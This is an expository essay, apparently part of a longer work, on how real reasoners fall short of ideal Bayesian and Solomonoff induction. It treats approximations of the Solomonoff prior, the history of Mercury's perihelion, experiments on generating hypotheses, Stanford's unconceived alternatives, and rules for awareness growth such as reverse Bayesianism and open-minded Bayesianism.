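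The smallest case has only two trees. One uses no earlier bits to predict the next, and the other uses only the last bit. Each has a prior of 1/2, and for simplicity we estimate the coins by Laplace's rule, although the real method uses a slightly different formula. Suppose the data are 010101010, and we use the first bit only as context. The remaining bits contain four 1s and four 0s, so the first tree assigns them a probability of 1/630. Since a 1 always follows a 0 and a 0 always follows a 1, the second tree assigns them a probability of 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. By Bayes' rule, the second tree's probability rises to 0.96. The combined forecast that the next bit is 1 is 0.82, while Laplace's rule alone gives 1/2.

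With questions about up to ten previous bits, there are about 10<sup>181</sup> trees. The method averages over all of them without listing any. At each point, it needs only the average of two probabilities of the data, one if the tree stops there and one if another question follows. To get the second, it multiplies together the averages from one level down, one for each answer. When a new bit arrives, the method updates only the eleven points along the path set by the previous ten bits.

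The exact sum that is out of reach for M is easy to compute here because the list is so much smaller. The list leaves out every pattern that depends on counting, arithmetic or distant events. A forecaster limited to the ten previous bits can't learn that 1s appear at the prime-numbered positions, and it treats the digits of π as coin tosses. These limits are close to the ones Carnap was willing to accept when he replied to Putnam. The method still compresses many kinds of file very well, and in 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues used it to build a working approximation of AIXI.

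Other methods use even fewer hypotheses. The *minimum description length* principle keeps only one, chosen to minimise the combined length of the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help. Solomonoff objected that a learner may need the other hypotheses, because when the chosen one fails on a hard new problem, parts of the others can be the best material for a replacement.

### Neth's dilemma

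The defence of the theory as a gold standard has to fit with its other defences. Critics say that the choice of machine is arbitrary, and defenders reply that the priors of all universal machines eventually merge. Critics also say that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that we can approximate it. Neth argues that the two replies don't work together:

1. A bounded reasoner can use an approximation only if it is computable. It should also be a full probability measure, because otherwise the reasoner will accept bets that are certain to lose money.
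2. Every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, by Putnam's diagonal argument.
3. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, so that one gives positive probability to a sequence the other excludes.
4. The theorem that makes the ideal priors merge doesn't apply to such a pair, because it requires a prior to give positive probability to everything the other does.
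5. So nothing guarantees that two approximations will ever agree.

The disagreement can even grow. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) showing that if one prior gives positive probability to something another excludes, it must also give positive probability to *polarization*, in which the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event approaches 1 as both receive the same data.

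Suppose Anna and Ben are forecasting a sequence of bits. Anna is certain that the bits are tosses of a fair coin. Ben gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and gives the other half to "every bit is 0". If the first twenty bits are 0s, Ben is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that every later bit will be 0. Anna still gives that a probability of zero, and more 0s won't change her mind. Before the first bit, Ben thought there was an even chance that the bits would all be 0 and that he and Anna would keep disagreeing in this way.

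Two people who use the same natural machine can still disagree forever because they impose different limits on it.

A referee of Neth's paper suggested that someone could avoid the problem by holding M as their real prior and using the computable numbers only to report it, as an engineer uses 3.14 for π. Neth doubts that any physical reasoner could have an uncomputable prior, since whatever it does follows some computable rule, but he doesn't claim to settle what determines which prior someone has. The comparison with π has a further weakness, because the engineer knows that 3.14 is off by less than 0.002, while nobody can state a useful limit on the error in an approximation of M.

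Solomonoff argued in his 2009 chapter that we rarely need to know this error. In practice, we need to know how well the approximation will predict new data, and we can estimate that by *cross-validation*, fitting the hypotheses to part of the data and testing them on the rest. This is sound practical advice, but using it means inferring future performance from past performance, which is itself induction. Cross-validation also works equally well for methods unrelated to M.

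One could also count priors as approximations only if they exclude the same sequences. Neth objects that this would build in assumptions beyond computability, which the theory was supposed to avoid. He is right, but some such assumptions are mild. Two forecasters of the sort Zimmermann and Cremers describe, built on different machines, both learn every computable sequence that arrives at a steady pace, so they come to agree on those sequences. Their agreement depends on an assumption about how fast the world produces data. A defender who accepts this assumption escapes much of the dilemma but can no longer call the method universal.

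### Does everything count as an approximation?

Sterkenburg makes a broader objection, arguing that *any* computable prediction method is an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and limits. For example, we could design a machine that runs a chosen forecaster immediately but counts to a trillion before it runs anything else. The machine is universal because it can eventually run every program, but if we stop it after a billion steps, only the chosen forecaster will have run. Even the rule "always say 1/2" is an approximation of M in this sense.

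So a method can be called an approximation of Solomonoff induction whether it predicts well or badly. Sterkenburg thinks the advice to "approximate M" amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Anyone who wants better advice has to argue for a particular machine and particular limits. In his view, these would be arguments for particular assumptions about the data, and it would be more honest to present them that way.

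This seems right about the slogan but less persuasive about the best of the constructions. Filan and colleagues prove a theorem about which sources their prior learns and how much extra loss to expect. The theorem holds for any universal machine that can simulate others without slowing them down too much. The machine that counts to a trillion also satisfies that condition, since a trillion steps is only a constant. Its delay makes the early forecasts worse, but the loss still grows only logarithmically. The rule "always say 1/2" has no similar guarantee, so the theorems give us a way to distinguish between methods that could all be called approximations.

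### Neural networks

Much of the recent interest in Solomonoff induction comes from people trying to understand neural networks. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to imitate it. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine with limited resources, and trained several kinds of network to predict the next symbol of the output. They concluded that such data are valuable for training general predictors.

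A forecaster does best when it matches the source's own probabilities, and here the source is a resource-limited version of the Solomonoff prior. Reducing the loss therefore moves the network towards that version's forecasts. The slow sum over programs takes place during training, so the finished network forecasts quickly.

Some hypotheses are lost here as well. Programs that exceed the limits never contribute, and long programs are rarely sampled. A particular 40-bit program appears about once in every trillion random samples, so a network is unlikely to learn its pattern from examples of it. The network may also be unable to represent some patterns, or training may fail to find them.

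Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for a bias toward simplicity in networks not trained to imitate M. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. The frequency of each function estimates its probability under the network's prior, before training.

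With seven binary inputs, a function is a table of 128 binary answers, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions. Sterkenburg reports that the networks' prior strongly favored simple functions, giving each function a probability of roughly 2<sup>−K̃</sup>, where K̃ estimates the function's complexity by how far Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, can shorten its table. Changing the distribution of the random parameters made little difference. Mingard and colleagues suggest that if the structure in real data is also simple, this preference would help explain why trained networks do well on new examples.

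They also point out a "qualitative similarity" between the networks and Solomonoff induction, since both include all hypotheses in principle and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones. In a 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg objects to taking this further. He agrees that the finding is interesting and possibly significant, but it connects the networks to one type of compression, and every computable predictor favours whatever is short in some code. Calling Lempel–Ziv a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity wrongly suggests that the networks' preference inherits M's guarantees. Those guarantees depend on giving weight to every computable pattern in an endless sequence, which no computable method does.

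The size of the tables strengthens his objection. A list of 2<sup>128</sup> functions is finite, so a prior can give weight to all of them without being universal in Solomonoff's sense. Tables of 128 bits are also so short that the choice of universal machine can completely change their Kolmogorov complexities. The agreement with Lempel–Ziv complexity is better evidence about the networks than agreement with "the" Solomonoff prior could be, because anyone can calculate Lempel–Ziv complexity and check whether the data in a particular problem compress well by that measure. Where they don't, the experiment gives no reason to expect the network to predict well.

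## How people come by hypotheses

An approximation of Solomonoff induction leaves out hypotheses by a stated rule, such as a limit on program length, whereas people do so without a rule and usually without knowing which ones. Astronomers left out hypotheses in this way for more than half a century while trying to explain Mercury's orbit.

### The drift of Mercury's orbit

Mercury travels round the Sun in an ellipse, and the ellipse itself slowly turns. The planet's closest point to the Sun, its *perihelion*, therefore moves forward a little with each circuit. Astronomers measure this advance in arcseconds, of which there are 3,600 in a degree. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, give this breakdown:

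| Source of the advance | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the observer's reference point | 5,025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
| The other planets and the Sun's slightly flattened shape | 10.0 |
| Observed total | 5,599.7 |
| Left unexplained | 42.6 |

The ellipse would take three million years to turn once at the unexplained rate alone. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found the discrepancy in 1859 by studying transits, in which Mercury crosses the face of the Sun. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) describes his evidence. Mercury's predicted position needed only small corrections to match eight November transits, but it needed much larger ones, which grew over time, to match five May transits. An extra advance of 38 arcseconds a century removed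 the mismatch. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43 in 1882, using better data and calculations.

According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, astronomers considered two explanations, unseen matter near the Sun and a different law of gravitation. Le Verrier had good reason to prefer unseen matter. In 1846 he had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and an observer in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position he predicted. That same year he called a change in the law of gravitation a last resort, as quoted in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017).

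So Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Nobody confirmed a sighting. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, which would have made it visible and perhaps detectable since antiquity. Newcomb and others suggested a ring of dust or asteroids instead, but a ring would have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways that observers did not see.

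Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The astronomer Asaph Hall showed that a power of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would produce Mercury's extra advance. But this change would also turn every other nearly circular orbit by about the same small angle on each circuit. The Moon completes 1,337 circuits a century to Mercury's 415, so its orbit would turn by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*, a cosmology paper that recounts the episode, notes that the change conflicts with accurate observations of the Moon.

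In 1915 Albert Einstein published general relativity, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. The theory predicts that the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun advances 43.0 arcseconds per century more than it would under Newton's theory, with no number adjusted to fit.

### What the astronomers lacked

Three things held the astronomers back. One was a *missing hypothesis*. Nobody had conceived of general relativity before Einstein, so nobody gave it any probability. The astronomers considered that some other law of gravitation might be true, but the specific laws they could write down were wrong.

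They also faced *uncomputed consequences*. Newton's theory had implied a particular advance of Mercury's perihelion since the seventeenth century, but nobody knew the figure accurately enough to see that it was wrong until Le Verrier calculated the pull of each planet by hand. Hall's law also had consequences for the Moon that somebody had to calculate.

Finally, there was *missing data*. Vulcan was a clear hypothesis with clear consequences, but only a search of the sky near the Sun could test it. The cosmology paper compares this case with two others in which a planet was out of place. A new planet explained the discrepancy for Uranus, and inaccurate data explained the one for Neptune, in the episode that involved Pluto. Only Mercury required a new theory, and no one could have known from the size of the discrepancy which explanation to try.

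A faster computer can work out more of a hypothesis's consequences, and a better telescope can collect more data, but neither adds a hypothesis to the list a person is considering. The ideal reasoner can lack only data, because it gave every program, including one for relativistic orbits, some weight before the first observation, and it knows what each program predicts.

Mercury alone might not have convinced the ideal reasoner of relativity. Another program could follow Newton's laws and add 43 arcseconds a century to the precession of Mercury's orbit. Storing a two-digit number takes only about seven bits, and the patched program would predict Mercury's position as well as a program based on relativity. Their other predictions would differ, such as how far the Sun bends passing starlight. An astronomer in 1880 could have added the 43 arcseconds by hand and forecast Mercury's position well,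 but had no way to arrive at relativity's prediction for starlight.

### All other problems

A person who knows that their list of possible causes is incomplete can keep some probability for causes not on it. The best-known test of how well people do this is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978; reprinted 2012). The study used a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, whose main branches included a flat battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

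Some participants saw a pruned version of the diagram with three main branches missing. If people who see the full diagram put 40 cars under those three branches and 8 under "all other problems", people who see the pruned one should put 48 under "all other problems". In the experiment, experienced mechanics raised their number for that category by only about half as much as they should have, and people without their training did worse.

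Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind, the labels may be so vague that people file a missing cause under a remaining branch, or people may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Only the first is a failure to think of hypotheses, and trusting the diagram is sensible if an expert drew it. The size of the effect is therefore an unreliable measure of how badly people search their memories.

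In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. In these experiments, though, somebody already knew the missing causes, so an expert could recall them, as a mechanic might recall the ignition system. Le Verrier could not have recalled general relativity because nobody had proposed it yet.

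### Guessing a rule from 2, 4, 6

Other experiments give people no list of hypotheses. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, they wrote down further sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

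Six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing by two", and one announced no rule. The successful six had tried eight sets on average before announcing, while the others had tried fewer than four. For 18 of the 22, the idea behind their first set became at least part of the rule they announced.

Most of the unsuccessful students tested sets they expected to fit. Someone who suspects "increasing by two" tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hears "yes" both times. Both "increasing by two" and "increasing" gave each "yes" a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the answers don't change the odds between them. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have separated the two rules. A reasoner who had given "increasing" some weight would still have been unsure after any number of sets like 8, 10, 12. The students' confidence suggests that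 many of them were not considering "increasing".

Learning that a guess was wrong did not always lead people to a substantially different one. One 19-year-old proposed, in turn, that each number was two more than the last, that the middle number was the average of the other two, that the gaps were equal, and that the same number was added each time. The last three are nearly the same rule in different words. She found the correct rule after 17 minutes.

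Wason thought the students had failed to try to refute their own ideas. Later work is more favorable to them. In *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories and the positive test strategy*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) consider a reasoner who has no list of the possible rules. They show that testing cases one expects to fit is a good policy when rules are *sparse*, meaning that each fits only a minority of possible cases. A case chosen at random will then probably fit neither the guessed rule nor the true one, so a "no" provides little information.

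The policy of testing expected successes fails on Wason's task because every set of numbers that fits the obvious guess also fits the true rule. Of the 8,000 ordered sets of three whole numbers from 1 to 20, 1,140 increase, including all 16 that increase by two at each step. If the true rule had been narrower than the guess, testing sets that fit the guess would soon have produced a "no".

About a fifth of people solve the task at the first attempt, according to Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*. Their own experiment divided 180 people into three equal groups and allowed each person three attempts:

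| Instructions | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| No training | 37% |
| List the properties of 2, 4, 6 and use them to make new sets | 38% |
| List the properties, then use their opposites to make new sets | 78% |

The group that used opposites tried fewer sets before each announcement than the untrained group, but their sets were more varied. They were more likely to try a decreasing set, which drew attention to the order of the numbers. So the improvement came from considering different ideas rather than collecting more data. The advice suits this task because "increasing" has an obvious opposite, but it may not work so well elsewhere. For example, it is hard to see which property of Newton's theory an astronomer should have reversed to get Einstein's.

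### A short walk through a large space

In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) begin with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who struggled for years to fit planetary orbits to circles and other curves before he tried an ellipse. Until then the ellipse had not occurred to him, so he had never evaluated it. Dasgupta and colleagues propose that people think of hypotheses by taking a random walk through a large space of possibilities, and that many well-known errors of judgment arise because the walk is short.

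The walk starts at one hypothesis, and a random process proposes another, often a similar one. If the proposal is at least as probable as the current hypothesis given the data, the walk moves there. If it is less probable, the walk moves only some of the time, for example half the time when the proposal is half as probable. Otherwise it stays where it is, which counts as another visit. The person's estimate of a hypothesis's probability is its share of the visits.

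Bayes' rule requires a sum over every hypothesis, but this procedure only ever compares two at a time. If it runs long enough, the shares still approach the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. Suppose there are two hypotheses, A with a probability of 2/3 and B with 1/3, and each step proposes whichever one the walk is not on. The average estimates for A are:

| Visits so far | Walk started at A | Walk started at B |
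|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The starting point matters a great deal after three visits but hardly at all after thirty. On this account, a question can change people's answers by changing where they start.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the idea on 59 people recruited online. Each person learned that a scene contained a certain object, such as a table, and had 20 seconds to estimate the chance that it also contained an object starting with a certain letter. Some questions asked about "any object starting with a C". Others mentioned typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with a C") or odd ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe). The probability was the same in all three versions. Typical examples raised people's estimates and odd ones lowered them, as the model predicts. In the model, a walk that starts at a cow soon moves to a more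 plausible object, which often begins with another letter.

The follow-up experiments gave less consistent results. With 180 people and different scenes, odd examples again lowered the estimates, but typical ones did not raise them. If people consider fewer hypotheses when they are hurried or distracted, both effects should grow. Among 62 people with only five seconds to answer, the effect of typical examples was stronger in the faster answers, but the effect of odd ones was not. Among 69 people who had to remember three digits while answering, only the effect of odd examples was stronger than in the first experiment.

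The number of visits that best fitted the data fell from 230 in the first experiment to 170 under time pressure and 110 with the memory task. This could suggest shorter walks, but the number of hidden objects per scene in the model also fell, from six to three to two. Because both numbers were free to change, the fit is weak evidence about either.

The model also helps explain why people give a hypothesis less probability when they think of it themselves than when someone else supplies it. People who have to find a hypothesis consider alternatives along the way, which they may never do if they are given a good one at the start. Giving people a list of hypotheses can therefore make them overconfident.

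The model best describes people failing to think of a hypothesis that they could easily have thought of. Everyone in the experiments knew what a chair was, and Kepler knew what an ellipse was. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that people can also build new hypotheses by combining familiar ideas, so there are far more possible hypotheses than anyone could hold in memory. But the experiments don't test how people acquire a concept that nobody yet has.

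### Alternatives that nobody had conceived

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are regularly in the astronomers' position. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, he considers *eliminative inference*, in which scientists rule out all but one candidate theory and accept the one left. This method is reliable only if the candidates include all the serious possibilities. According to *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he thinks human minds are "not well-suited to exhausting" them.

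Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, which Ruhmkorff (2011) summarizes in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the same features in their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might cause both. Francis Galton missed the idea that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on others. August Weismann did not conceive that specialized cells could each keep a full copy of the hereditary information. Later generations adopted all three ideas. Stanford concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has conceived, and that we should therefore use today's theories without fully believing them.

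An older argument, the *pessimistic induction*, holds that present theories are probably false because most past ones proved false. One reply is that present theories are much better. Stanford thinks his version avoids this reply because it concerns scientists instead of theories, and today's scientists are probably no more imaginative than Darwin. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero report in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (2023) that the philosopher Juha Saatsi doubts that Stanford's argument is so new.

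Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied in 2008 that a community can think of theories that its individual members miss. Modern science has far more people, and they are better connected, so it should search more widely than Darwin's contemporaries did. The Mercury case only partly supports this reply, because a whole community worked on the problem and still took 56 years to find the answer.

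In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) argues that science has become *more* likely to miss alternatives. Gentleman amateurs could pursue any idea they liked, whereas professionals need their colleagues' approval for jobs and grants. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies more highly when they supported a conventional treatment than an unorthodox one, although the evidence was equally strong. The experiment is good evidence of conservatism, but it concerns ideas that somebody has already proposed. Unless researchers stop looking for ideas they expect reviewers to reject, it doesn't bear on whether they think of new ones.

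Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's cases are a biased sample. Stanford looks at theories that scientists later discarded, and if scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, the replacement will nearly always be something nobody had thought of. Theories that have lasted cannot serve as counterexamples, because nobody can yet say whether they have unconceived rivals. In addition, Darwin, Galton and Weismann were working on the same problem, so at most one of their theories could have survived.

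Suppose that a field has only four plausible theories and scientists discover them one at a time. By the time they reach the fourth, which is true, they have overlooked a better alternative three times. The record would look the same if there were 400 plausible theories and they had reached only the fourth. Past failures show that scientists are slow to think of alternatives, but not how many alternatives remain. This point seems to deserve more weight than the appeal to larger communities, because it applies however imaginative scientists are.

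It does not justify assuming that there are only four. Ruhmkorff accepts that a scientist who believes the only remaining theory needs some reason to think that no serious rival is missing. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* treats finding such a reason as the main challenge for *scientific realists*, who hold that our best theories are at least approximately true.

Mizrahi argues that philosophers, too, often fail to think of serious objections to their views, so by Stanford's own reasoning they should not believe his conclusion. At most, though, this is a reason to hold the conclusion less firmly, not a reason to think that the list of scientific theories is complete.

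Some realists argue that a replacement usually keeps part of the old theory. Apart from the effect of the wobble of the Earth's axis, Newton's laws account for about 93 per cent of the turning of Mercury's ellipse, and general relativity keeps those results as a very good approximation. Stanford replies that this helps only if we can tell in advance which parts will last. In 1859 Le Verrier had no way of knowing that Newton's formula would survive as an approximation while the idea of gravity as a force would not.

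## Reasoning about hypotheses one has not thought of

An astronomer in 1880 might well have suspected that nobody had yet thought of the right theory of gravity. Bayes' rule offers no obvious way to act on such a suspicion. If the probabilities of the known theories already add up to 1, a new theory has to start at zero and, as Romanovskiy (2022) points out in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, stay there. Philosophers call coming to think of a new possibility *awareness growth*, and they disagree about how a reasoner should prepare for it and which beliefs to keep afterward.

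### None of the above

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. If the kitchen follows the safety rules, each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20 per cent. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen follows the rules and about 1 in 3,000 if it doesn't, so if she began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, she is now 99.99997 per cent sure that the kitchen breaks the rules. Then it occurs to her that the test strips might be contaminated and would turn positive whatever was in the food.

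In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested leaving room for such thoughts with a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the hypotheses one has thought of is true. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all's share. But Shimony advised against giving that share a number, and it is easy to see why. Suppose the inspector had started with 10 per cent on the catch-all and 45 per cent on each of her two hypotheses. To apply Bayes' rule, she needs the probability of five positive tests if the catch-all is true:

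| Chance of five positives if the catch-all is true | Probability of the catch-all after the tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 1/32 | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.07% |

The catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", makes no definite prediction, so she has no reason to pick one row over another. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability.

The ideal reasoner avoids this problem because removing any two hypotheses from M and rescaling the rest leaves another mixture with definite forecasts, though nobody can calculate them. A person could use a crude substitute and treat each test under the catch-all as a fair coin toss, as in the middle row. The inspector would then at least have a warning, because her results are about a hundred times more probable under the coin-toss assumption than under "the kitchen is dirty". (A low probability alone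 would mean little, since any particular long sequence of coin tosses has one.) But "each test is a coin toss" is a definite third hypothesis, so she would still need a catch-all for everything else.

Many philosophers have concluded that the catch-all is useless, and that Bayesians should give probabilities only relative to the possibilities they have thought of. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends the orthodox view, on which a reasoner has a single set of probabilities over a fixed space of possibilities and changes them only by Bayes' rule. In de Canson's example, someone holding a wrapped book has thought of novels and poetry but has never heard of short stories. If the giver loves experimental writing, this person has good reason to think the book is probably neither a novel nor poetry. They know enough about the alternative to judge how likely it is, even though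 they can't describe it.

Physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors had to abandon could give a high probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories they have thought of is true. De Canson adds that catch-alls are no harder to understand than many other hypotheses. A person with no training in physics who hears the names of two rival theories understands neither, and even experts often can't say how strongly the evidence favours one theory they understand over another. If Bayesians had to exclude hypotheses because their probabilities are hard to assign, they would have to give up much of what they study.

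On her account, becoming aware of a new possibility always means dividing an existing one more finely. The person with the book already had the possibility "something else" and learns to distinguish short stories within it.

De Canson seems right that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability, provided there is a record to base it on. For example, an inspector might know that in a tenth of past cases with five positives out of five, the cause was something her colleagues had not listed. She could then give the catch-all a probability without using the table, but she still wouldn't know what to expect from the sixth dish. For fundamental theories, the record is hard to interpret because, as Ruhmkorff's objection to Stanford brought out, a history of missed alternatives doesn't show how many remain.

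### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for the moment of discovery itself, and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. A person who becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a newcomer gets 0.25. The old hypotheses now share the remaining 0.75 in the same proportions as before:

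0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30

The ratio is still 3 to 2. If evidence later refutes the new hypothesis, Bayes' rule returns the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The name comes from the fact that Bayes' rule also keeps the ratios among the remaining hypotheses when it removes one.

The rule does not determine the 0.25. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) makes this point and proposes an extra assumption that narrows the choice. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the model to discoveries that rule out something the person had thought possible.

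In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that rational people sometimes break the rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. This new possibility makes "warm friends" much more plausible relative to "affair", so the ratio between the probabilities of these two old possibilities ought to change.

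Another example concerns a cinema that is showing either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realize that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. To put numbers on it, suppose you thought the two genres equally likely. You now think there is an 80 per cent chance that the language is easy, that 70 per cent of films with easy language are thrillers, and that 30 per cent of the difficult ones are. The probability of a thriller becomes

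0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

and the ratio of thriller to comedy has moved from 1 to about 1.6. Steele and Stefánsson also mention physicists who first heard of special relativity and, once they accepted it, changed their minds about whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light.

Defenders could say that in the cinema your awareness first grew, with the ratios intact, and then you learned something. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because no new evidence arrived that could explain the second step. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead divides the process into revising the set of possibilities and then extending one's beliefs to the new set. He argues that other counterexamples, from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, show that we need a theory of the revision before we can state a rule for the extension. Romanovskiy accepts that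 the rule of preserving ratios has exceptions but thinks it can still be part of a general procedure.

The counterexamples matter less if we apply the rule only to hypotheses in Solomonoff's sense, each of which fully specifies how to predict the data. After the data x, the odds between two of them are w<sub>1</sub>ν<sub>1</sub>(x) to w<sub>2</sub>ν<sub>2</sub>(x). These odds don't depend on any other hypothesis, so someone who uses only a few of the ideal reasoner's hypotheses, weighted in their original proportions, will keep the same odds between them when adding another. "The film is a thriller" is more like "the next bit is 1", which several hypotheses can agree on. Its probability is an average over all the hypotheses, so adding one can raise or lower it. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible for mutually exclusive theories, which is where its supporters mostly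 use it.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn combine the catch-all with fixed ratios in what they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior is a symbol, τ, that never gets a value. The inspector's two hypotheses each start at ½(1 − τ). After the five tests, she can't calculate the probability of either, because the formula contains τ and the catch-all's unknown prediction. But both unknowns cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, so she can still conclude that a dirty kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one. The "silent" version drops the symbol too, and every probability carries the condition "if one of my hypotheses is true".

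When the inspector thinks of the contaminated strips, she takes a prior for that hypothesis out of τ, as if she had thought of it before the meal. She can then count the five tests in its favour. Assuming that one of the three hypotheses is true, the posterior probability of contaminated strips is 99.97 per cent if the priors are equal, and still 98 per cent if the prior for contaminated strips is only 1 per cent. So evidence she already had can support a theory she has only just thought of, which is hard to explain on standard Bayesian accounts. Astronomers similarly counted what they already knew about Mercury's orbit in favour of general relativity.

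However, a hypothesis invented after seeing the data can easily be made to fit them. Suppose a forecaster has only the fair-coin hypothesis and sees twenty irregular tosses. Somebody then proposes a "law" that lists those twenty results and continues with 1s forever, and the forecaster gives it a prior of one in a thousand. The law assigns the data a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis assigns them about one in a million, so the law's probability jumps to 99.9 per cent. A 0 soon refutes it, but somebody can then propose another law that includes the new tosses.

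A stream of such proposals can mislead the forecaster forever, even if the coin is fair and that hypothesis was on the list from the start. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis. The ideal reasoner avoids this problem because, before the first toss, it gave very little weight to programs that merely store the data.

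The paper also offers a "forward-looking" method that restores a version of the guarantee. The method treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the forecaster did, so old data gives the hypothesis no advantage. The law then starts with a probability of one in a thousand and stays there until it predicts something new.

Giving a new hypothesis only part of the total probability limits the harm it can do if it is bad. If it enters with probability q, the forecaster's new forecasts are a mixture in which the old ones have weight 1 − q. By the same reasoning as for the regret limit, the forecaster can lose at most −log<sub>2</sub>(1 − q) bits more on all future data than it would have lost without the new hypothesis. For q = 0.25 that is 0.42 bits, so adding a hundred hypotheses at 0.25 each could increase the loss by 42 bits. But if their probabilities shrink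 from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16 and so on, the total increase never reaches 0.8 bits, however many are added. The shrinking probabilities thus protect the forecaster from an endless supply of bad hypotheses, although the philosopher John Earman complained that drawing new theories from a catch-all leaves less and less probability for later ones.

The forward-looking method also has a serious drawback: it would stop the inspector from counting her five tests in favour of contaminated strips. If she introduced that hypothesis at a probability of 1 per cent, she would need three more positive dishes to make it more likely than a dirty kitchen. Similarly, Mercury's orbit would not have counted as evidence for relativity. We want known data to support Einstein's theory but not a hypothesis made by writing down twenty tosses, and the obvious difference is that Einstein adjusted no number to fit the data.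 The ideal reasoner measures this difference by description length, which a person can only estimate, in a language they may have chosen after seeing the data.

### Missing a hypothesis and missing an implication

One objection to the cinema example was that nobody's awareness had really grown. If you already thought the owner simple-minded, you should have expected a simple film, so you were only working out what your existing beliefs implied. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of what you needed to make the inference, but lacked the idea that a film's language can be easy or hard.

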